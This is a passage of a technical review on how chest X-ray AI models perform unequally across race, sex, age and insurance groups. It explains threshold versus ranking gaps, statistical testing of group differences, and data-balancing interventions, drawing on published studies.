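# Reducing demographic bias in radiology AI by changing the data, and whether the gains hold at other hospitals

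## How radiology models come to perform differently between patient groups

Radiology AI models estimate how likely a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, is to show a given finding, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Hospitals can use them to prioritize images waiting for a radiologist or to provide a second reading. Many of these models make more errors for some groups of patients than for others, with groups defined by race, sex, age or type of health insurance. A difference in a performance measure between groups is called a group gap.

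Some remedies for performance gaps between patient groups change the training objective, which is the quantity minimised during training. Others, called data-handling interventions, keep the same objective but change which patients' images go into the training set, how people or programs label and process them, or whether artificial images are added. Each data-handling intervention depends on an assumption about how the data produced the gap, and an assumption that is right at one hospital can be wrong at another. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays.

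### From an image to a decision

A classifier learns from labeled images. Few radiologists have time to label 200,000 images for research, so developers mostly take the labels from the reports that radiologists wrote during ordinary care. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) does this with a rule-based program. The program searches the summary section of each report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, and classifies each mention as positive ("moderate bilateral effusions"), negative ("no evidence of pulmonary edema") or uncertain ("cannot exclude pneumothorax"). It then merges the mentions into one label for each of 14 observations, which is positive if any mention is positive.

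One of the 14 labels is "No Finding", which the program assigns when it has marked no disease as positive or uncertain. If the program misses the only mention of a disease, a sick patient's image is therefore labeled healthy in the training set. The report can also differ from the image. In *CheXpert Plus*, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) found that the best automatic labels reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.93 against radiologists' readings of the reports, but only 0.44 against their readings of the images.

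The training recipe of Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, is typical of its period. They shrank each image to 256 × 256 pixels and fed it to a DenseNet-121, a neural network with 121 layers. For every finding the network outputs a score p between 0 and 1. The computer compares p with the label y, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not, through the cross-entropy loss

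−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The loss is small when the score is close to the label and large when it is far from it. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower the average loss over all training images. This average does not take patient group into account, so a group that supplies 3% of the images supplies about 3% of the terms.

Someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which the model calls an image positive. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose the one that gave the best F1 score for all patients combined. This is a "shared" threshold, meaning it is the same for every group.

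### The public datasets

Five public collections of chest X-rays recur in this research. Besides CheXpert, they are MIMIC-CXR (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*); ChestX-ray14, an expansion of ChestX-ray8 (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017); PadChest (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019); and VinDr-CXR (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022).

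| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients | Source of the labels | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, US | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | Program, from reports | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, US | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Program, from reports | Yes |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, US | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Program, from reports | No |
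| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | about 67,000 | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest | No |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 2018–2020 | 18,000 | no patient identifiers | 17 radiologists, from the images | No |

The patients in MIMIC-CXR are quite different from those at the NIH Clinical Center. MIMIC-CXR includes people who came to an emergency department, while the NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital that admits patients because one of its institutes is studying their illness.

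Only the first two datasets record race. For MIMIC-CXR, researchers obtain it by linking patients to a separate release of hospital records. CheXpert Plus supplies it for the Stanford images, along with ethnicity and insurance type. More broadly, *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review by Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023), cites a survey in which only two of 23 chest X-ray datasets (8.7%) reported race or ethnicity.

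### Ranking and error rates

Two kinds of measure are used to compare a model's performance between groups, and they can give conflicting results. The first kind measures how well the model ranks images and needs no threshold. An example is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

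Error rates require a decision threshold. Among images with the finding, sensitivity is the share the model labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of images without the finding that the model labels positive.

Suppose that in group A a model's scores, before the network converts them to values between 0 and 1, are normally distributed with mean 0 for images without the finding and mean 1.5 for images with it, both with standard deviation 1. In group B every score is 0.4 higher. The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative image has mean 1.5 and standard deviation √2 in both groups, because the extra 0.4 cancels. Both groups therefore have an AUROC of Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

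Now set a threshold of 0.66 for everyone.

| Group | Threshold | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.86 | 80% | 25% |
| B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 89% | 40% |
| B, own threshold | 1.06 | 0.86 | 80% | 25% |

The model ranks images equally well in both groups but makes quite different errors in them. Raising B's threshold by 0.4 removes this difference without retraining. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found no significant race gap in AUROC within either hospital across 117 chest X-ray models, although many of them had a significant gap in false positive rate. Changing the threshold cannot remove a gap in AUROC, because such a gap means the model separates sick from healthy patients less well in one group.

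Which group is worse off depends on the finding. If the score is for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), group B gets more false alarms, but the model misses 20% of group A's sick patients and 11% of group B's. If the score is for "No Finding", group B is worse off because the model calls 40% of its sick patients healthy, compared with 25% of group A's. This error, called underdiagnosis, is a false positive for "No Finding" and a false negative for a disease label.

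Even when a model has equal error rates in two groups, its positive calls can be correct more often in one than in the other. If sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 25% in both groups, but 40% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, a positive call is correct 68% of the time in the first group and 26% in the second. When disease rates differ, only a perfect classifier can match the groups on all these measures at once, so a claim that an intervention "reduced bias" means little without a named measure.

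### The findings of 2021 and 2022

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and on the three combined (707,626 images). They measured underdiagnosis as the false positive rate for "No Finding" and compared it between groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In CheXpert, women and patients aged 20 to 40 were most affected. In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, men and patients over 80 were most affected, though the estimate for the oldest group was based on only 37 images labelled "No Finding".

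They also checked whether the models were simply noisier for these groups, which would raise both false positive and false negative rates. Instead, the false negative rate for "No Finding" mostly fell where the false positive rate rose, which they interpreted as selective underdiagnosis. This pattern rules out noise alone, but a uniform shift in scores would also produce it, as in the worked example, and such a shift can have several causes.

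Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that one shared threshold should be expected to give unequal errors when the share of images labelled "No Finding" differs widely between groups. In CheXpert, that share was 7% to 9% among white, Asian and Black women over 40, and 15%, 14% and 21% among white, Asian and Black women under 40.

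Their other objection is that the test set came from the same hospitals as the training set. If doctors had underdiagnosed a group, some of its sick patients would be labelled "No Finding" in both sets. A model that repeated the doctors' mistakes would then look fair, because the test would count correct detections of disease in those patients as errors.

Bernhardt and colleagues did not suggest that the models were fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might carry clinicians' bias. They also held that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ between groups, because a patient wrongly called healthy goes without care. That seems right about the harm, but it doesn't establish what caused the gap, which anyone choosing a data-handling intervention needs to know.

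In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists generally believe nobody can do this from an X-ray. In tests that included images from other hospitals, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

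They then tried to explain how models predict race, and mostly failed. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Removing the brightness that marks dense bone left the AUROC for identifying Black patients in MIMIC-CXR at 0.96. In most cases, models could predict race from one ninth of the image almost as well as from the whole. Models can predict sex and age about as well as race. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report AUROCs of 0.98 or more for sex in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and 0.92 or more for whether a patient is 60 or older.

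How well a patient's race, sex or age can be predicted from a model's internal features is its demographic encoding. Encoding does not prove that a disease model uses the information. It does make use possible, and Jones and Glocker show how. They write the probability of a label y given an image x as an average over groups a:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x).

When the image reveals the patient's group, p(a | x) is close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for the rest, so the model can learn a separate rule for each group that reflects its disease rate. In the worked example, suppose the model recognises the groups, and 10% of A's images and 17% of B's show the finding. By Bayes' rule, B's log-odds of disease are higher by ln(0.17/0.83) − ln(0.10/0.90), about 0.6, for the same visible signs. One unit of score equals 1.5 units of log-odds, so the shift is about 0.4 units of score. A modest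 difference in disease rates is therefore enough to produce the whole gap in the table, even with accurate labels and enough images.

### Routes from the data to a gap

When a group is scarce in the training data, a network may rank that group's images less well. In the MIMIC-CXR data of the 2021 study, for example, white patients made up 68% of the sample with known race, Black patients 19%, Hispanic patients 6% and Asian patients 3%. Interventions for scarcity include resampling (dropping or repeating images so that groups appear in chosen proportions), adding images from other hospitals, and generating synthetic images.

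Scarcity can't fully explain the differences in performance, though. The 2021 study identified high underdiagnosis in Black and Hispanic patients, even though Asian patients were the smaller group. Repeating images also doesn't add patients who were never scanned. The 2023 review by Gichoya and colleagues gives the example of cardiac arrest outside hospital, where bystanders are less likely to resuscitate Black and Hispanic patients. Those who survive to be imaged may differ from those who died, and repeating the survivors' images may worsen the bias.

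Bernhardt and colleagues argue that when disease rates differ between patient groups, the relation between what the image shows and what the patient has can still be the same in every group. Resampling can therefore correct the performance gap if it balances disease within groups as well as the groups themselves. Reweighting the training loss or adjusting thresholds can also correct it.

When one group's labels are less accurate, the relation between image and label differs between groups. The same shadow is labelled as disease in one group and "No Finding" in another, and changing the proportions of the training data can't fix this. Bernhardt and colleagues considered relabelling the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one. Demographic encoding also affects how much harm the worse labels do. When Jones and Glocker deliberately marked 25% of one group's positive training images as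 negative, accuracy for that group fell more if a network could easily recognise the group. They found no significant loss where the AUROC for recognising it was below 0.9, but it was above 0.9 in every chest X-ray comparison they ran.

Acquisition settings are the conditions under which an image was taken and processed, including the view, the scanner, whether the machine was portable or fixed, the exposure and the contrast. In a standard chest X-ray, the beam passes from back to front. Patients too ill to stand get a portable X-ray from front to back, in which the heart lies further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos and colleagues warn that a model trained on few such images may mistake that shadow for an enlarged heart. If one group more often has its X-rays taken in bed, the error will mostly affect that group. Interventions that target acquisition settings include recording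 the view and adjusting for it, or processing images so that those from different scanners look more alike.

Groups can also differ in how advanced their disease is when they are scanned, for instance because doctors refer one group later. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) calls this a presentation disparity and says it is unclear whether it can be fixed in general without collecting better data. It adds that when the difference is biological, a disease may not be equally easy to see in every group, so a performance gap alone does not prove that the model is at fault.

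The last route is the shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no clinical basis. The 2023 review describes pneumonia and COVID-19 models that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. If one hospital has more pneumonia and also treats more patients of one race, such a model will give patients of that race higher scores overall. Distorting, cropping or masking the images is meant to destroy the pattern while leaving the disease visible. This seems unlikely to work for race itself, because much of the racial signal survived when Gichoya and colleagues degraded and cut up their images.

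### What changes at a new hospital

An internal test uses held-out images from the training hospital, while an external test uses images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Any of these causes of unequal performance between patient groups can differ at the external hospital.

Disease rates differ widely between chest X-ray datasets. The label "No Finding" applies to 33% of frontal training images in MIMIC-CXR and 9% in CheXpert, according to the counts in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*. In VinDr-CXR's training set, it applies to 71% of images. Pleural effusion appears in 40% of CheXpert's studies and 4% of VinDr-CXR's training images.

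The datasets also differ in how the images were taken. About a third of MIMIC-CXR's images are portable front-to-back X-rays, while VinDr-CXR contains only the standard back-to-front view. A program produced Stanford's labels from reports, whereas radiologists produced Hanoi's from the images, and "No Finding" in ChestX-ray14 means the absence of a different list of diseases. An external test can therefore show a larger or smaller gap between patient groups partly because the labels were produced or defined differently.

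Suppose an intervention has removed the extra 0.4 from group B's scores at the first hospital. At the second, group B's patients more often have portable X-rays, and their scores rise by 0.4 again. The false positive rates return to 25% and 40%, even though the model has not changed and its AUROC within each group is still 0.86.

Models' ability to recognise race carried over between hospitals in tests by Gichoya and colleagues, but disease rates do not. A model could therefore recognise a group correctly at a new hospital but apply a disease rate that held only where it was trained. Researchers can check this for sex and age in all five datasets, but for race only between Boston and Stanford.

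## Do the groups differ in ranking or at the decision threshold?

Changing the decision threshold can close a gap in error rates between groups, but not a gap in how well the model ranks their images. Anyone planning to collect new data to reduce a gap should therefore first check which kind it is.

Until recently, the evidence came from single models. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained a model to predict "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR. At a shared threshold, the model had a higher false positive rate and higher sensitivity for Black patients than for white patients, but its AUROC did not differ significantly between the two groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found the same pattern between race groups using only one image per patient. Lotfinia and colleagues then tested whether the pattern holds across many models,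 findings and hospitals.

### One threshold for each of 117 models

Lotfinia and colleagues used nine public image encoders, which are networks already trained to turn an image into a list of numerical features. Three were trained on medical images and six on general ones. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and fitted a logistic regression for each encoder and each of 13 findings, which gave 117 models. They fitted each model to the features of up to 100,000 training images pooled from several hospitals.

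Each model's threshold was the score that 80% of the validation images with the finding met or exceeded, and it was the same for every patient group at every hospital. For AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate, the gap was the highest group value minus the lowest. The race groups were white, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients in MIMIC-CXR, and white, Black and Asian patients in CheXpert.

### How large a gap chance produces

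The gap between the highest and lowest group values can't be negative, so sampling noise pushes it above zero even when a model works equally well for everyone. If four groups have the same true AUROC and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the expected gap is about 0.04. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias can mislead comparisons, especially when some groups are small. After they corrected for it on a real dataset, the differences between groups were no longer significant.

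To find out how much of a gap is noise, Lotfinia and colleagues drew test patients at random with replacement, 1,000 times. In each draw b they computed the value m*ⱼ of every group j, subtracted that group's value m̂ⱼ in the full test set, and took the range of the remainders:

Δ°(b) = maxⱼ(m*ⱼ − m̂ⱼ) − minⱼ(m*ⱼ − m̂ⱼ).

The subtraction removes any true difference between the groups and leaves only noise, so the average of Δ° over all draws is the gap expected by chance. The p value is roughly the share of draws in which Δ° is at least as large as the observed gap, and they corrected it for the number of models tested. They also reported a critical value, the average of Δ° plus 1.645 standard deviations. A gap must exceed roughly this value to reach p < 0.05 even before the correction.

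Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients, keeping all of each patient's images together. This matters because the MIMIC-CXR test set has 44,636 images from only 11,179 patients, and images of the same person resemble each other. To show the effect, they shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. A test that treated images as independent still gave p < 0.05 for 52% of the gaps in false positive rate. Resampling patients reduced this to 5%, the rate expected by chance.

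### Race gaps within each hospital

| Measure | Hospital data | Median race gap | Expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | MIMIC-CXR | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 of 117 |
| AUROC | CheXpert | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 of 117 |
| False positive rate | MIMIC-CXR | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 of 117 |
| False positive rate | CheXpert | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 of 117 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the median model produced 12 more false positives per 100 images without the finding in the race group with the highest false positive rate than in the group with the lowest. In CheXpert, the difference was 6. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients from the same hospital and age band with the same X-ray view, the gap in false positive rate remained significant in 88 of the 117 models.

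The contrast between AUROC and false positive rate appeared with all nine encoders. Two had originally been trained on some of the test images, but excluding these two encoders did not change the result. The contrast also appeared in 299 further models, including some whose encoders were trained on race-balanced images. Even an untrained encoder with random weights led to a significant gap in false positive rate for all 13 findings, so the encoders' training probably did not cause the gap. The models shared the images, the labels, and a logistic regression with one threshold for everyone.

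If a model simply gives one group higher scores, that group should have both a higher false positive rate and higher sensitivity. In MIMIC-CXR, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. Among patients under 40, for example, Hispanic patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for white patients. The evidence from CheXpert is weaker, with the same pattern in 48 models compared with 39 expected. No race gap in sensitivity was significant on its own at either hospital.

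### What "not significant" leaves open

The models may have ranked images less well in some race groups than in others, even though the AUROC gaps were not significant. In MIMIC-CXR, the median critical value was 0.082, so a true gap of 0.06 would usually not have been significant. With normally distributed scores and a false positive rate of 25% in both groups, a model with an AUROC of 0.86 in one group and 0.80 in another would find about 80% of the disease in the first group and 70% in the second.

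Lotfinia and colleagues checked how often the test detects a gap by adding random noise to one group's scores. The test detected a gap 25% of the time when the noise produced a median AUROC gap of 0.042, and 64% of the time when the median gap was 0.078. They suggest that future studies set a margin in advance and test whether the difference between groups falls within it.

Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*. They compared how well their model detects airflow obstruction from chest X-rays across sexes, age groups and ethnic groups inferred from surnames. Performance differed significantly in 13 of 54 comparisons. They could not conclude in any of the 54 that the groups were equal to within 0.05. The test set of 708 patients was too small to settle most of the comparisons.

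Much larger studies have the same problem because disease is rare. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which covered 45,602 women, 25 of 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Even with 300 cases, a sensitivity of 80% has a 95% confidence interval about 9 percentage points wide.

### Sex, age and insurance

The results for sex resembled those for race. False positive rates differed significantly between women and men in 93 of 117 models in MIMIC-CXR, 55 of 117 in CheXpert, 46 of 54 in PadChest and 36 of 90 in VinDr-CXR, but in none of 54 in ChestX-ray14. AUROC differed significantly in only eight models, all in PadChest. Seven of these detect an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women than for men.

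Age was different because the groups often differed in ranking as well as at the threshold. Within hospitals, the AUROC gap between age groups was significant in 64 of 117 models, and the gap in false positive rate was significant in 116. Zhang and colleagues had also found large age gaps, with a much lower AUROC for "No Finding" in older patients. Moving a threshold can't fix a gap in AUROC. The model may not be the only cause, since older patients often have several conditions at once, which can make their images harder to read.

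The AUROC gap between patients with different types of insurance was significant in 59 models. But the groups also differed in age. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the images from people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital and age band, no AUROC gap was significant, and the number of models with a significant gap in false positive rate fell from 116 to 18. Smaller groups make the test weaker, which explains some of this change, but the median gap in false positive rate also shrank from 0.089 to 0.063. Chance alone would produce a gap of 0.054.

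### How pooling hospitals can create a race gap

When Lotfinia and colleagues tested patients from all hospitals together, the race gap in AUROC was significant in 40 of the 117 models, but it was not significant in any model when they tested either hospital alone. The median race gap in false positive rate rose to 0.210 in the pooled test.

The race groups came from the two hospitals in very different proportions. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. Suppose a model's false positive rate is 10% for everyone in Boston and 30% for everyone at Stanford, and each patient has one image. The pooled rate is then 10% for Hispanic patients and about 25% for Asian patients, a gap of about 15 points, even though there is no gap between races within either hospital.

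This effect does not explain all of the fall from 40 models to none. The median AUROC gap was almost the same in the pooled data (0.059) as in MIMIC-CXR alone (0.060), but the gap expected by chance was larger in MIMIC-CXR (0.046, compared with 0.035) because it had fewer patients. Some of the 40 gaps may therefore be real differences in ranking that the single-hospital tests were too weak to detect. Reporting each hospital separately is still safer, because a pooled result can't show whether race or hospital is responsible for a gap.

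### Gaps in published studies

Lotfinia and colleagues also re-tested group gaps published by other researchers. They examined 22 studies, nine of which reported both the results and the sizes of the groups. Only 1 of 34 gaps in AUROC was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate. One of the 36 was the underdiagnosis gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021. In MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate for "No Finding" differed by 0.122 between groups defined by race and sex, while chance would produce a difference of about 0.036 after allowing for repeated images.

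The AUROC count is weaker evidence than it appears, because 20 of the 34 gaps come from one study of abdominal CT, which compared the same age and sex groups for ten versions of a model. Only eight come from chest X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues also lacked the original scores, so they estimated the noise from the group sizes. In simulations with a true AUROC gap of 0.10, this method detected the gap in about 71% of studies, or 37% with a more cautious estimate of the noise. The results on error rates are firmer, as 16 of the 21 gaps from chest X-rays remained significant after allowing for repeated images.

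### Matching the patients in the test set

An earlier study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), examined why the error rates differ. It trained DenseNet-121 models on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set each threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. It then kept the models and thresholding rule the same but resampled the test images so that the race groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates.

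False positive rates before and after matching were:

| Label and dataset | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Finding", CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| "No Finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 21% → 21% | 19% → 21% | 16% → 18% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 22% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 15% → 16% |

For "No Finding", the gap vanished in CheXpert and shrank from 8 points to 2 in MIMIC-CXR. Age is a plausible reason, because Black patients in the CheXpert test set were on average seven years younger than white patients, and the model's outputs for younger patients tended towards "No Finding".

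For pleural effusion, the gap in sensitivity remained after matching. Sensitivity was 72% for Black patients and 78% for white patients in CheXpert, and 80% and 85% in MIMIC-CXR. In CheXpert, the AUROC was also somewhat lower for Black patients (0.85, against 0.87 for white and 0.88 for Asian patients), so a new threshold would not remove the whole difference. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients than for white patients, which suggests that the gap there arises at the decision threshold.

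Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images, and the gaps hardly changed. In MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate for "No Finding" was 25% for Black patients and 19% for white patients, whichever hospital had supplied the training data. They took this as a sign that the mix of patients in the test set causes the gap, rather than a bias learned in training. That is reasonable, but a fault shared by both hospitals' labels could produce the same result.

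Matching also doesn't help any patient. Sick Black patients at the Boston hospital were still more likely to get a false "No Finding". But matching does show that a gap can shrink because the test patients changed, so comparisons before and after a data-handling intervention need the same test set.

### The case for and against a threshold for each group

If the groups differ at the decision threshold, the simplest response is to set a separate threshold for each group, which requires no new images. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test any method of changing it.

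Zhang and colleagues object that separate thresholds can break the link between a decision and the patient's risk. In the earlier example, the two groups' scores differ by 0.4. If 10% of group A and 17% of group B have the disease, the difference in disease rates explains this shift, and the shared threshold of 0.66 corresponds to a risk of about 9% in both groups. Raising B's threshold to 1.06 makes the error rates equal, but the model then flags B's patients only above a risk of about 15%. It would flag a patient in A with a 10% risk but not a patient in B with a 12% risk, which is hard to defend if a clinical guideline recommends follow-up above a certain risk.

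In the second scenario, 10% of each group has the disease, and B's scores are higher only because more of its X-rays come from portable machines. The shared threshold then flags A's patients at a 9% risk of disease and B's at a 5% risk. A separate threshold for B would correct this error. The AUROC and error rates are the same in both scenarios, so a hospital can't use them to tell which scenario applies.

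Calibration can help distinguish the two scenarios. A model is calibrated if, say, 9% of the patients to whom it assigns a 9% risk have the disease. In the first scenario the model can be calibrated in both groups, but in the second the same scores can't be calibrated for both. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in calibration error between Black and white patients for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, which is evidence against using separate thresholds there. But they measured calibration against labels from the same hospital's reports, so Bernhardt and colleagues' objection about biased test labels applies here too.

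Researchers also disagree about values. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want equal underdiagnosis rates even when disease rates differ, whereas under the risk argument, treating patients with equal risk alike comes first. Zhang and colleagues add that not every gap needs correcting, and that forcing equality can leave everyone worse off. In their experiments, changing the training objective to equalise error rates worked only by making the model worse for all groups.

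Separate thresholds also have practical problems. The hospital must know each patient's group and have enough images from that group to set a reliable threshold, and the threshold must suit the hospital where it is used. In *FairREAD*, Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) fitted thresholds on CheXpert for eight groups defined by sex, age (under 60 or not) and race (white or not). For an ordinarily trained model with these thresholds, the largest difference in error rates between any two groups was 0.18 for an enlarged heart and 0.08 for pleural effusion. On MIMIC-CXR, the differences were 0.47 and 0.30. Gao and colleagues had deliberately exaggerated the group differences in their CheXpert data, so the increase may be unusually large, but they also warn that group thresholds can become extreme and generalise badly.

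Another option is to keep one threshold for all patients but choose it to protect the group with the most missed disease. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, tried this for rare findings. For each finding, they picked the threshold with the highest sensitivity in the worst-off group, provided that at least 5% of positive calls were correct. In MIMIC-CXR, the share of rare findings missed in the worst-off race group fell from 95% to 88%, while positive calls for rare findings rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies. In VinDr-CXR, the share missed in the worst-off sex fell from 51% to 16%, while positive calls rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies. The VinDr-CXR result is based on only 56 positive labels. Pham and colleagues present their method as a way to measure the problem, not as a remedy ready for hospitals.

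### Consequences for data-handling interventions

When a study changes the training data and reports a smaller gap in false positive rate between groups, the new data may not have been necessary, because moving the old model's threshold might have narrowed the gap as much. To rule this out, the study needs to report AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate for each group, and compare the new model with the old model at a newly chosen threshold. If the gap in false positives shrinks while the gap in missed findings grows, the new data may only have shifted the scores.

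The results of Lotfinia and colleagues make this check important for race and sex, but they don't show that adjusting thresholds would solve the problem. Race data came from only two US hospitals, and all the models were logistic regressions on fixed features. The same comparison is still needed for models with encoders retrained for the task, at thresholds chosen by clinicians. New or better data have a clearer role where the ranking itself differs, as it did between age groups within hospitals and between men and women for enlarged hearts in PadChest.

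## Balancing the sexes and races in the training set

If a model ranks one group's images less well because the training set contains few of them, the obvious remedy is to raise that group's share. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of sex balance by training chest X-ray models on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women, then calculating AUROC separately for women and men.

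### Training without one sex

They used ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, three network architectures (DenseNet-121, ResNet and Inception-v3) and 20 random splits of the data. Every split had 48,568 images in ChestX-ray14 and 27,147 in CheXpert, and the women's and men's images included equal numbers of cases of each disease. Differences in AUROC therefore could not be due to the size of the training set or the number of disease cases.

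Larrazabal and colleagues found that models trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. This was true for all three architectures and both datasets. When one sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUROC was still significantly lower than with 50%. A balanced set gave each sex about the same AUROC as a set made up only of that sex. The paper plots the drops in AUROC but does not state their average size. Its significance tests also compare splits that reuse many of the same images, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the p values suggest.

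Ordinary datasets are much less extreme. Women supply 43.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14, about 40% in CheXpert and 48% in MIMIC-CXR. The experiment shows that what a network learns from one sex does not fully carry over to the other, which matters for a small collection with few women. It doesn't show that raising women's share of CheXpert from 40% to 50% would help, because the benefit levels off somewhere between 25% and 50% and nobody tested the steps in between. Black patients supply about 5% of CheXpert's images, well below 25%, but an experiment on sex can't show whether racial imbalance has the same effect.

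### Whether anatomy explains the sex gap

Adding more images of women to the training set may not close a performance gap between the sexes if women's X-rays are harder to read. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, and according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), this can hide an abnormality from radiologists too.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this explanation on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each disease on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using ten random splits. They kept one image per patient because some patients had far more images than others (up to 184 in ChestX-ray14). Where possible, they chose an image labelled with the disease because they suspected many "No Finding" labels were wrong.

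The share of women in the training set strongly affected the results for some diseases, but for others one sex did better whatever the share. In ChestX-ray14, models for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) ranked men's images better even when trained only on women. In CheXpert, the gap favored women. Breast tissue is present in both datasets, so it can't easily explain why the gap reverses.

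Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. AUROC fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. The crop is an imprecise test because it also removes the lower lungs, where some disease is visible. The reversal between hospitals is stronger evidence against the anatomical explanation.

In a later external test, pneumothorax models trained on 50% women showed a large gap between men and women only on ChestX-ray14's test images, whether they were trained on ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert. The gap therefore depended more on something about the test images than on the source of the balanced training set.

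*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes a possible cause. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray, and models use the drain as a shortcut for the diagnosis. In both datasets, models were more likely to call patients without a drain negative. They performed worse on patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, or a drain but no pneumothorax. If men with a pneumothorax have drains more often than women with one at a hospital, the model will miss more women there, even if the training set has equal numbers of women and men.

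### Dropping, repeating and weighting images

Developers can balance a dataset in several ways. Suppose a training set has 8,000 images of white patients, 35% of them labeled "No Finding", and 2,000 images of Black patients, 44% of them labeled "No Finding". These rates are close to those Zhang and colleagues report for MIMIC-CXR.

Suppose a training set has 8,000 images of white patients and 2,000 of Black patients. To balance it by group alone, a developer can drop 6,000 randomly chosen images of white patients or show the network each image of a Black patient four times. The developer can also use every image once and multiply its term in the training loss by a weight. Weights of 0.625 for white patients and 2.5 for Black patients make each group count as 5,000 images.

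To balance by group and label together, the developer can keep equal numbers of all four combinations. The smallest combination has 880 images, so only 3,520 images remain. The other option is to weight each image by

w(y, z) = P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z),

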